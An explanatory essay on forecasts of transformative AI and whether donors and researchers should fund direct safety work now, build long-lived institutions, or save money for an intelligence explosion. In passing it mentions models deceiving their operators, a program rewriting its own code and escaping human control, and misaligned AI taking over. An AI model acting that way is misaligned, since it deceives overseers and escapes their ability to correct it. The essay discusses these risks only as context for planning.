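# Forecasts of Transformative AI and the Value of Long-Lived Institutions

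## What is being forecast and what is being decided

A donor, a company founder or a young researcher who wants to do good could spend the next ten years working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), or building something meant to last, such as an endowment, a university institute or a new field of study. The better choice depends a great deal on whether AI will transform the world, and when. Some people in the industry expect it to do so within a few years, mainly because AI systems have begun to speed up research on AI itself. If they are right, an institution designed to last a century may still be recruiting staff when the transformation comes. If they are wrong, people who put off building such institutions will have lost time that more money can't make up for.

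A long-lived institution is an organisation, endowment, field or body of rules meant to pursue its purpose for decades or centuries. An endowment is capital whose income pays for the work. A university replaces its staff and students every generation, a regulator depends on a statute, and a treaty body depends on the continued consent of states. A research field has no owner and continues through journals, teachers, and students who become teachers. All of these produce their benefits late. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that if only the next three years of impact count, quicker options beat most attempts to found a field, start an organisation or finish a doctorate. Over longer periods the ranking can reverse.

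Direct safety work means technical research, policy and related work that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI within the next few years. Examples include testing whether a model deceives its operators and drafting a law on how companies must report accidents. Some projects belong to both classes. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019, according to Newsletterly's profile *Helen Toner*. The centre publishes on present-day AI agents, and as part of a university it can continue long after its founders leave. The director of a safety institute still has to choose between spending a gift on twenty researchers for a year and putting it into an endowment that pays for one indefinitely.

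### Transformative AI and neighbouring terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained the term on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he listed three ways in which a system might qualify:

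- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of a human worker.
- It could drive the transition itself, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might.

Karnofsky was measuring consequences, so a system can count as transformative while it lacks many human abilities.

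Readers tended to picture something too small when they saw the term "transformative AI". To correct this, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars. *Defining unpacking transformative AI* reports that some policy writers still use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine. Ord prefers to define the threshold by its effects, and suggests the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. He picks that point because plans that mature before it can run their course, while later ones will probably be heavily disrupted,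 which makes it the date that matters for anyone founding an institution. *A personal letter on transformative AI*, addressed to friends and family outside the field, concedes that expecting transformative AI at all is still a minority view.

Two other terms describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it plainly and plan for it, but once they are in the haze they cannot agree on whether they have entered it. He notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading systems at the time already counted as AGI.

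### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, making capability rise far faster than before. If the gains come from better algorithms alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, it is a software intelligence explosion. The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

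A few years later, Good (1966) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many writers date to 1965. He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The speed of any intelligence explosion depends on how much harder each further improvement would be, which the argument leaves open. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

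The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity". John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier for accelerating technical change, apparently without superhuman intelligence in mind. Vinge reasoned largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, a window that still has a few years left. He also passed on a colleague's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. His most relevant claim for institutions is that existing models of the world must be discarded at the Singularity. Taken literally, this means nobody can say whether a university founded in 2027 would be worth anything afterwards.

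Takeoff is the passage from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence, and its speed determines how abrupt the change would be. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one lasts years or decades. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord contrasts an older picture, in which a single program rewrites its own code and escapes human control before anyone can react, with the current process, in which thousands of researchers are gradually handing over coding and simple experiments to AI. An institution would have some time to act during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it would have to rely on what it had already done.

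### Why dates for different milestones do not compare

Forecasters often use the same name for different thresholds. Karnofsky cites a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, uses the same phrase for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI could meet the first definition decades before it meets the second.

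Survey dates are an imprecise measure of expert opinion, because the answers for the same threshold can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded or the year it is asked. The same survey also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 45 years, but all occupations only within 122 years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reviews the earlier surveys, describes the two questions as logically equivalent in intent. When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put the question about occupations to 774 respondents, their combined answer was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than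 the answer from a similar survey the year before.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks three milestones along a single path. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that come AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. The time between such milestones is very uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, estimates the gap between AGI and an AI that could, with its own laboratories and factories, deliver a century of technological progress in one year. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years and a 25% chance that it is over fifty. Someone who shares that view could expect AGI in 2030 and still think an institution might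 be able to work until 2080.

Respondents to the survey question about occupations were told to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord puts the delay between feasibility and effects at anywhere from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Before that, its members had not settled whether to allow for such a slowdown. A donor has to allow for government action, and so should read the group's dates as early ones.

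### How to read a forecast

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. "Short" and "long" describe where most of the probability lies. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster holds the following view of some milestone (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
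| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 65% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 80% |
| 2046–2065 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2065, or never | 10% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, but there is a 70% chance that the milestone comes after that year. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out 10% of the probability at each end, runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2065. The distribution is skewed because it stops at the present on the left but trails off over decades on the right.

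Asked for one number, this forecaster would say "four years". Most listeners would take that to mean some time from 2029 to 2031, but those three years hold only about 23% of the probability. A foundation with a project that needs until the end of 2035 might well drop it on hearing "four years", even though the project has a 35% chance of finishing before the milestone. Whether 35% is good enough depends on how much the project would achieve, which a median doesn't measure. Two people who both accept the table could also argue, one warning of a 30% chance within two years and the other insisting that the milestone is as likely as not to come after 2030. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement about timelines is of this kind.

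Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027* is named after the modal year of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was already 2028 when it came out in April 2025, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to the end of 2030. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with the new medians and overstated how much later the forecasts had become. The AI Futures Project corrected this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Part of the confusion comes from how people interpret a forecast year. In his Forethought essay, Ord remarks that most people treat it as the date when they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

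### How long timelines became short

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Helen Toner (2025) recalls in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive in ten or twenty years. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come within thirty, and concluded that preparing for it was a waste of time. In 2016 Karnofsky needed thousands of words to defend just a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Toner argues that many of today's sceptics expect human-level AI in the 2030s or 2040s, which would once have put them in the short-timelines camp. Ord's example of someone with a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

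A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knows. The commenter described a room full of computational physicists who laughed aloud at the idea that AI might soon take their jobs. The objection fairly describes opinion outside the field, but within it the shift goes well beyond Toner's acquaintances. Large surveys of AI researchers also moved toward shorter timelines between 2022 and 2023. This does not show that the new dates are right, since Good's contemporaries could also have pointed to a confident expert.

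The shift changes how much time a long timeline gives an institution. A university founded in 2027 would be only eighteen years old in 2045. A person who wants to build for a century therefore has to rely on the far tail of the distribution, or on the hope that the institution will still be useful after the transformation, because the median forecast of today's sceptics is too early to support the case. But a decade is enough time for some slow work. The people who used to call ten or twenty years "short" took it as a reason to begin preparations that might take decades, such as international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build.

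The choice therefore depends on three quantities besides the date. The first is the institution's durability, meaning both whether it survives and whether it avoids value drift, the gradual departure from its founders' purpose. The second is how much of its value outlasts the transformation. A school that trains experts may have nothing left to teach, while a treaty might still bind the states that signed it. The third is what the same money and people would achieve elsewhere, above all in direct safety work. Two donors who agree on every row of a table like the one above can still choose differently if one expects an endowment to be worthless after superintelligence and the other expects it to be worth more than ever.

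## The view that direct safety work should come first

Some donors, researchers and charities have already chosen direct safety work, and a few are putting nearly everything they have into the next few years. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. The danger is greatest if it arrives early, because researchers will have had little time to learn how to control it and governments little time to make rules for it.
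3. Few people are preparing for an early arrival, so each extra person or dollar achieves more there.
4. Money and institutions kept for later will be useless after a catastrophe and redundant after a success.

This view does not require certainty about dates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but that they also might not. For someone who thinks human extinction is a possible outcome, a modest chance of their arriving that soon is enough reason to act.

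### Why money would lose its value

In *AI #181* (August 2026), Mowshowitz argued that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible on making it go well. If it goes badly, he argues, the donors will be dead or humanity will already have lost, and money will not help. If it goes well, funding will be abundant and the chance for a gift to change the outcome will have passed. High investment returns don't justify waiting, because the larger fortune would still arrive too late. He also thinks investing in AI companies speeds up what the donor is worried about.

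Mowshowitz was attacking the advice of the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz accepts some hedging across different futures and does not object to personal savings. He is just as urgent about careers, and tells employees of the leading AI companies to move to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

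The post *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) gives examples of what a dollar can buy in 2026 but not in 2028. The Trump administration is still forming its position on AI, candidates who care about AI safety are running for office, and young people are deciding whether to enter the field. One of its examples, the midterm elections, has already passed.

Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics, applies similar reasoning to his own household in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026). He and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they gave $142,488, or 81% of their adjusted gross income, and drew $72,000 from their ordinary savings to do so. He sees roughly three futures: things go very badly and savings are mostly useless, things go very well and everyone is rich, or AI turns out not to matter much. Their savings would buy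 them a better life only in the third, which he thinks is becoming unlikely.

The couple are not risking poverty. If they paid off their house, they would still have about $1 million, which together with rent from tenants would bring in around $100,000 a year. Kaufman is giving away personal savings, which goes further than Mowshowitz asks, and he now thinks the couple should also stop paying into their retirement accounts.

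Kaufman's forecast for 2028 only partly supports the argument. He gives a 10% chance to futures that have gone very badly, 10% to very good ones, 35% to strange ones in which people are alive but things are not clearly good, and 45% to a world that has not changed substantially. The claim that reserves are either useless or redundant covers only the very bad and very good futures, which make up 20% of his forecast. He warns readers not to put much weight on these numbers, and the picture could become clearer after 2028. Kaufman also doubts that moderately higher savings would help much in a bad future that people survive. That is plausible for a family, but less so for a foundation with billions of dollars or a court whose rulings people still obey.

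### Organisations that have changed course

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, changed its focus in 2025. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced the decision on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had divided its effort among many causes. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons for the change:

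- AGI by 2030 had become plausible, which was much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier.
- Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern AGI, so there was still a chance to influence them.
- The charity thought it could help more people take that chance.

80,000 Hours gave up nearly all its research into careers unrelated to AI and much of its work on building the effective altruism movement, a community of people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with the almost finished book version of its career guide. It described the decision as a bet that might fail, and it still did not think everyone should work on AI. It suggested that people in other fields ask whether their projects should produce results sooner.

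The largest funder in the field has moved in the same direction. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It committed as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025.

A sixfold rise in two years weakens the premise that few people are preparing, at least in terms of money. People who can start and run projects may be scarcer than money. Kaufman left a large technology company in 2022, and his household's donations have since fallen to about a third of their earlier level, adjusted for inflation. He thinks the move was well worth it, because many projects mainly lack someone dedicated to starting them. If he is right, the case for urgency is now stronger for careers than for donations.

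### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

People who share a forecast can still disagree about which part of it to plan for. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney separates the chance of each timeline from its leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if that timeline is correct. One of his arguments for planning around short timelines is that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it probably comes from worlds in which AI arrives unusually early. The typical catastrophe might then happen on a 20th-percentile timeline, where the forecaster gives only a 20% chance of AI arriving by that date. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe should prepare for that date, even though it is well before the median.

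The table below tests this with invented numbers for three forecasters who agree about when AI will arrive but disagree about the risk of catastrophe once it does.

| When AI arrives | Chance | Risk falls with time | Risk stays level | Risk is always high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 20% | 30% | 8% | 95% |
| In 4 to 10 years | 30% | 5% | 8% | 90% |
| Later | 50% | 1% | 8% | 80% |
| **Overall risk** | | 8% | 8% | 86% |
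| **Share of that risk from the first 3 years** | | 75% | 20% | 22% |

Two of the forecasters put the overall risk at 8%, but only one of them places most of it in the first three years. The argument needs both a low overall risk and a steep fall in risk the later transformative AI arrives. The pessimist can't reach the same conclusion, because the risk is already 80% if AI arrives late and can't be much higher if it arrives early. Delaney gives pessimists the opposite advice, which is to concentrate on the worlds in which humanity still has a chance. In the table, about 70% of the pessimist's estimated chance of survival comes from late arrival.

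The risk may fall over time for several reasons. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on how timelines should affect careers, draws on the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects world leaders to pay more attention as the years pass and existing safety work to mature. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that a longer wait gives people worried about AI time to gather resources and understand the problem better. However, Delaney notes that a longer wait also makes it more likely that an autocracy, notably China, will lead AI development.

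Even if most of the risk comes early, effort might not reduce it. The forecaster who expects risk to fall places 6 percentage points of it in the first three years and 2 points afterwards. If hurried work can remove a hundredth of the early risk while patient work can remove a tenth of the later risk, the patient work prevents about three times as much. Advocates of urgency reply that early arrival is easier to prepare for, since people already know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to matter. But knowing the politicians is of limited use if they won't listen, and Delaney concedes that the Trump administration may be unusually unreceptive to AI safety regulation.

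*Timelines to what?* considers a choice that many young people face. Someone could take a policy job in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If they plan around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. The essay then replaces that date with Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the important decisions about AI will be made. He puts 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. The degree is then the better option, because the student would miss the 15 points before 2029 but gain 40% of the next 45, which is 18 points.

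The answer reverses when the essay counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work in the following eight years. The loss rises to 45 points while the gain stays at 18, and the essay concludes that it is better to turn up at the fire at once "with a less powerful hose". *Timelines to what?* admits that its factor is crude and may be quite wrong. Any factor above 1.2 would have reversed the answer, so the conclusion depends on a small change in a number that nobody can measure well. An institution that takes a long time to build would need a larger gain in effectiveness than the student to justify the delay. On Greenblatt's estimate, before any extra weight for early work, an institution that achieved nothing until the end of 2032 would miss 40 points and would then have to be about 1.7 times as effective as direct work to catch up.

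Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines only "a bit stronger" and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast. In the previous section's invented forecast, that is the end of 2028, two years before the median. The same rule would give someone who expects AI much later a later date, and perhaps enough time for a doctorate. Delaney also thinks people with identical forecasts should divide the work, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts preparing for very early arrival and high-school students preparing for later arrival.

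### Switching plans later

Delaney's other main argument for urgency is that people who prepare for AI to arrive early will have time to make a new plan if it comes late, but people who prepare for it to arrive late will have no time to make one if it comes early. This holds for many individual choices. For example, a policy analyst who starts work in 2027 can still take a master's degree in 2029.

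The argument fails for work in which each step depends on the one before. Delaney makes an exception for community building, which nobody can rush at the end, and says that some international agreements may also need many steps in sequence. Suppose a research community doubles every two years because its members train new members. After a four-year delay, it will always be a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been. Extra money might speed up recruitment, but it can't produce people with ten years' experience in two years. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years, which gives them a reason to value the later worlds more.

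The switch may also never happen. A person who resolves to do urgent work now and slow work later can make the same resolution every year if the forecast date keeps moving later. The obvious protection is to decide in advance what would count as being wrong. 80,000 Hours promised to look for signs that its strategy was failing, but set no threshold in its announcement. Effective Altruism Forum user untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

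### If the expected years pass quietly

In the invented forecast from the previous section, there is a 50% chance that the milestone comes after 2030. In that case, donors who had spent everything by 2030 would have nothing left for the dangerous period. New donors might replace them. Kaufman expects people who made money in the AI boom to start giving more soon, and sees this as a further reason to spend now on organisations that will be able to use the new money well. But Carol N (2026) points out in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the funding platform Manifund, that much of this future money is tied up in AI companies. If progress stalled, their shares would probably fall, so the field would find it hardest to rebuild its reserves when spending them early had been a mistake.

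Lost credibility may be harder to recover than lost money. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, warns of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. A commenter on the forum post *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble* agrees that effective altruists overestimate how near AGI is and will lose some credibility, but argues that even a 10% chance of AGI from current methods would be more than enough to justify their work.

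That is a sound answer about what to do, but it doesn't prevent a loss of credibility. If the chance is 10%, the warning will look mistaken nine times out of ten, even when acting on it was right. Careful wording gives some protection. 80,000 Hours said that AGI by 2030 was plausible and far from guaranteed, so it would not be proved wrong if AGI hadn't arrived by then. But much of the public would remember only the year, as the newspapers did with *AI 2027*. People who had never named a date would lose credibility too. Anyone campaigning for an AI treaty in 2035, for example, would have to persuade legislators who remembered the earlier warnings.

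## The view that resources should be kept for the explosion itself

William MacAskill expects advanced AI about as soon as many advocates of urgent spending do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Yet he thinks large donors should keep most of their money until the explosion has begun, and that some institutions are worth building now because people will need them during it. Both conclusions depend on the explosion lasting years, with many decisions that people can still influence, rather than being a single moment that settles everything.

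### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, describe such a period in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI that can do research would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress, at the recent pace, in less than ten. To show how fast this is, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

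People can't think ten times faster and elections don't happen sooner, so faster technological development wouldn't just produce the same history at a higher speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology develops at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the interview, MacAskill doubted that Congress would come close to keeping up even if it sat around the clock.

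Their case for expecting such speed compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold and the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. AI's faster growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows at nearly AI's rate.

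Progress grows more slowly than effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects and calculate that total effort would have to grow at least 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. To be cautious, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, because thinking alone can't speed up drug trials or build laboratories. In their conservative scenario, where a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year.

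The wide margin matters only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, because if people still had to do some essential part, they would slow down the rest. The allowance for slow experiments is also an assumption, and nobody has measured it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably match human research effort within two decades and that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century. MacAskill acknowledges that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, reject many of his views.

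### What can't wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments where humanity's response would greatly affect the value of present and future life. Losing control of AI is one. A dictator might also build an automated army that never refuses an order, or a terrorist might engineer a pathogen far worse than the Black Death. Governments would have to decide what rights to give digital minds that may be conscious, and who owns the resources of the Solar System.

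Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, needs attention now. They expect misaligned AI to take over and make the other problems irrelevant, and aligned AI to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some of the other problems do not need attention now. There is little point in paying people to search for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster, and rules for nanotechnology can probably wait because the technology will come late. The same reasoning counts against endowing an institute whose only product is research that AI could redo in a week.

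Other problems will arise before superintelligence can help solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. Others could not then use superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could promise now that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them, since a fifth would be immense wealth. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede, however, that a promise to share power is very hard to make credible.

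Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much while people still have to consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of outer space, where it predicted major new agreements by around 2027. The last significant agreement had lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so a rule adopted in 2027 might still apply when companies are mining asteroids.

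MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building or reforming several institutions in advance:

- Governments could change their procurement and confidentiality rules so that civil servants working on sensitive matters can use the best AI, and could pay enough to recruit technical experts.
- AI companies could settle how their systems should behave in rare but critical cases, such as a president giving an order that may violate the constitution.
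- Machine learning researchers could form a union that refuses to work for companies that cross certain lines. They would have to do it before AI automates their jobs, because they would lose most of their bargaining power afterwards.
- States could require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System.

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* also proposes an independent organisation that would test the character of AI systems, including when they refuse requests, and hold developers to their own published standards.

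Few of these preparations need to last a century. A researchers' union would have done most of its work by the time AI took over research, whereas a space treaty might shape what follows for much longer. But all of them have to be in place early, so this view does not support an institution that will take thirty years to become useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much of the preparation has little downside if the explosion never comes. That is true of better government hiring, but less true of a treaty that takes up years of diplomats' attention and leaves every signatory with obligations.

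### Why a large donor might wait

The argument so far is for acting early, so MacAskill's advice to spend late is surprising. He explained this advice in July 2026 in an informal discussion with Tom Davidson, a colleague who studies AI timelines and takeoff. Forethought published the discussion as early-stage research.

MacAskill and Davidson begin with investment returns. They think philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect their money to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the stock market doesn't seem to have priced it in. In the comments on Manifund's newsletter, one reader objected that if such returns were easy to foresee, many more people would be buying the shares. Another replied that obvious choices such as Nvidia had already far outperformed the market. Those investments have paid off so far, but a further tenfold rise would require the shares to be underpriced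 again.

Next, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a hard deadline, because money will remain useful after it arrives and might go further during the explosion than before it. A charity that receives ten times its usual budget today has to find, train and manage new staff, which takes years. If AI could fully replace human workers, the charity could buy as much skilled work as it needed. To advance the most useful fields ahead of the others, they suggest directing AI researchers to biodefence, information security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. They also mention neglected subjects that need little besides thought, such as population ethics.

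They also expect intellectual work to become cheap relative to other things, and large institutions to be slow to adapt. A faster donor might then find what they call "crazy philanthropic bargains". The money could, for example, help prevent a future in which only a small elite can get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

Waiting is better than spending now if the product of three numbers is above one: the growth of the investment, the chance that the money will still be usable, and what a later dollar achieves relative to a dollar today. With tenfold growth and an even chance that the money is still usable, waiting is better if a later dollar achieves more than a fifth as much as one today. With hundredfold growth and the same chance, the threshold is a fiftieth. Mowshowitz's objection that donors may be dead or humanity may have lost is therefore not enough on its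 own, because a 50% chance of that only halves the product. He also needs his other claim, that money will achieve very little if things are going well.

MacAskill and Davidson raised doubts about their own case. New money might pay for the best projects before the saved money could, and a richer world might offer fewer good opportunities. Spending too much could attract grifters or distort a field. They also think the case is much weaker for small donors. This is probably because someone with $10,000 can give all of it to the best project available today, while someone with $10 billion would soon run out of projects that good.

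MacAskill's most serious worry is that giving away large sums well may depend on a long series of slow lessons, in which case he thinks the whole argument might fail. For example, a foundation that wants to know whether its training programme produces good regulators has to wait until the graduates have worked as regulators, and a million AI researchers can't make that happen sooner.

### Foundations bound by a constitution

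A donor who plans to give in 2032 may want to use the money for something else by then. MacAskill and Davidson treat this as a form of value drift, and discuss ways for donors to bind their future selves. One is to hand control of the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution states what the money is for, so that the donor can no longer spend it on a new company or a larger house.

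The trustees could still drift, so the value of this protection depends partly on how well institutions have kept to their founders' purposes in the past. The constitution must also leave room for things nobody can describe yet. If it restricted grants to charities with human staff, the foundation couldn't buy the AI labour that was the reason for waiting. If it merely told the trustees to benefit humanity, they could justify almost anything. A better constitution might set a fixed goal, such as preventing any small group from seizing power, and leave the methods to the trustees.

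Such a foundation may not need to last long. If the explosion comes within ten years and the trustees spend most of the money during it, the constitution has to hold for about as long as a senior employee stays in a job. If the explosion comes later, the constitution would have to hold for much longer, which is harder. Because the gift is irrevocable, a donor who changes their mind for a good reason can't get the money back.

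### Manifund's reply

Carol N answered MacAskill on Manifund's behalf in August 2026, after reading a draft of his argument. The draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the figure should be more like 30–50%.

A donor with $10 billion would spend $500 million under MacAskill's figure and $3–5 billion under Carol N's. If the rest then grew tenfold, the donor would have $95 billion in the first case and $50–70 billion in the second. Following Carol N would mean giving up at least $25 billion later to spend at least $2.5 billion more now. Either way, the donor would keep at least half of the original budget beyond 2029, so neither MacAskill nor Carol N goes nearly as far as Mowshowitz.

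Carol N expects total giving to grow faster than any investment in AI. Many people whose wealth is tied up in AI companies have promised to give but haven't begun. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one speaker calls the growth of this money a real and important trend. Carol N estimates the giving still to come at $100 billion a year. If a gift's impact is proportional to its share of all philanthropic funding, early donors have a great advantage. The first two rows of the table below follow Carol N's example, and the other two separate the effect of new donors from that of investment growth.

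| What the donor does | Donor gives | Others give | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives this year | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| Waits; new donors arrive and everyone's holdings grow tenfold | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |
| Waits; new donors arrive but nobody's holdings grow | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Waits; everyone's holdings grow tenfold but no new donors arrive | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |

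The tenfold growth does not change the donor's share, because it applies to everyone. The share falls because new donors arrive, and would fall just as far if AI stocks never rose again. The example therefore depends on how much of the promised money arrives, and when. If only a tenth of it did, the donor who waited would still have only about a 9% share.

Carol N presents the proportional rule as a simple model, and whether it holds depends on what the money is for. It suits an election, where each side's spending partly cancels the other's, but not a stockpile of protective masks. $10 billion buys ten times as many masks as $1 billion whatever other donors do, at least until there are enough.

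The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less effective. With the figures in the first two rows, if each doubling of total spending achieves the same additional amount of good, giving $1 billion now would do about 70 times as much good as giving $10 billion later. If quadrupling spending doubles the good achieved, giving now is only about 2.6 times better, and waiting would be better if AI labour made each dollar buy more than about seven times as much work. If every dollar achieves as much as the last, waiting is ten times better.

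Carol N's other argument is that organisations need calendar time. A new charity has to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders. Funders also need practice, since they can evaluate only the grants they have already made. Carol N doubts that moving quickly from small gifts to huge ones works well, a concern similar to MacAskill's own worry about learning.

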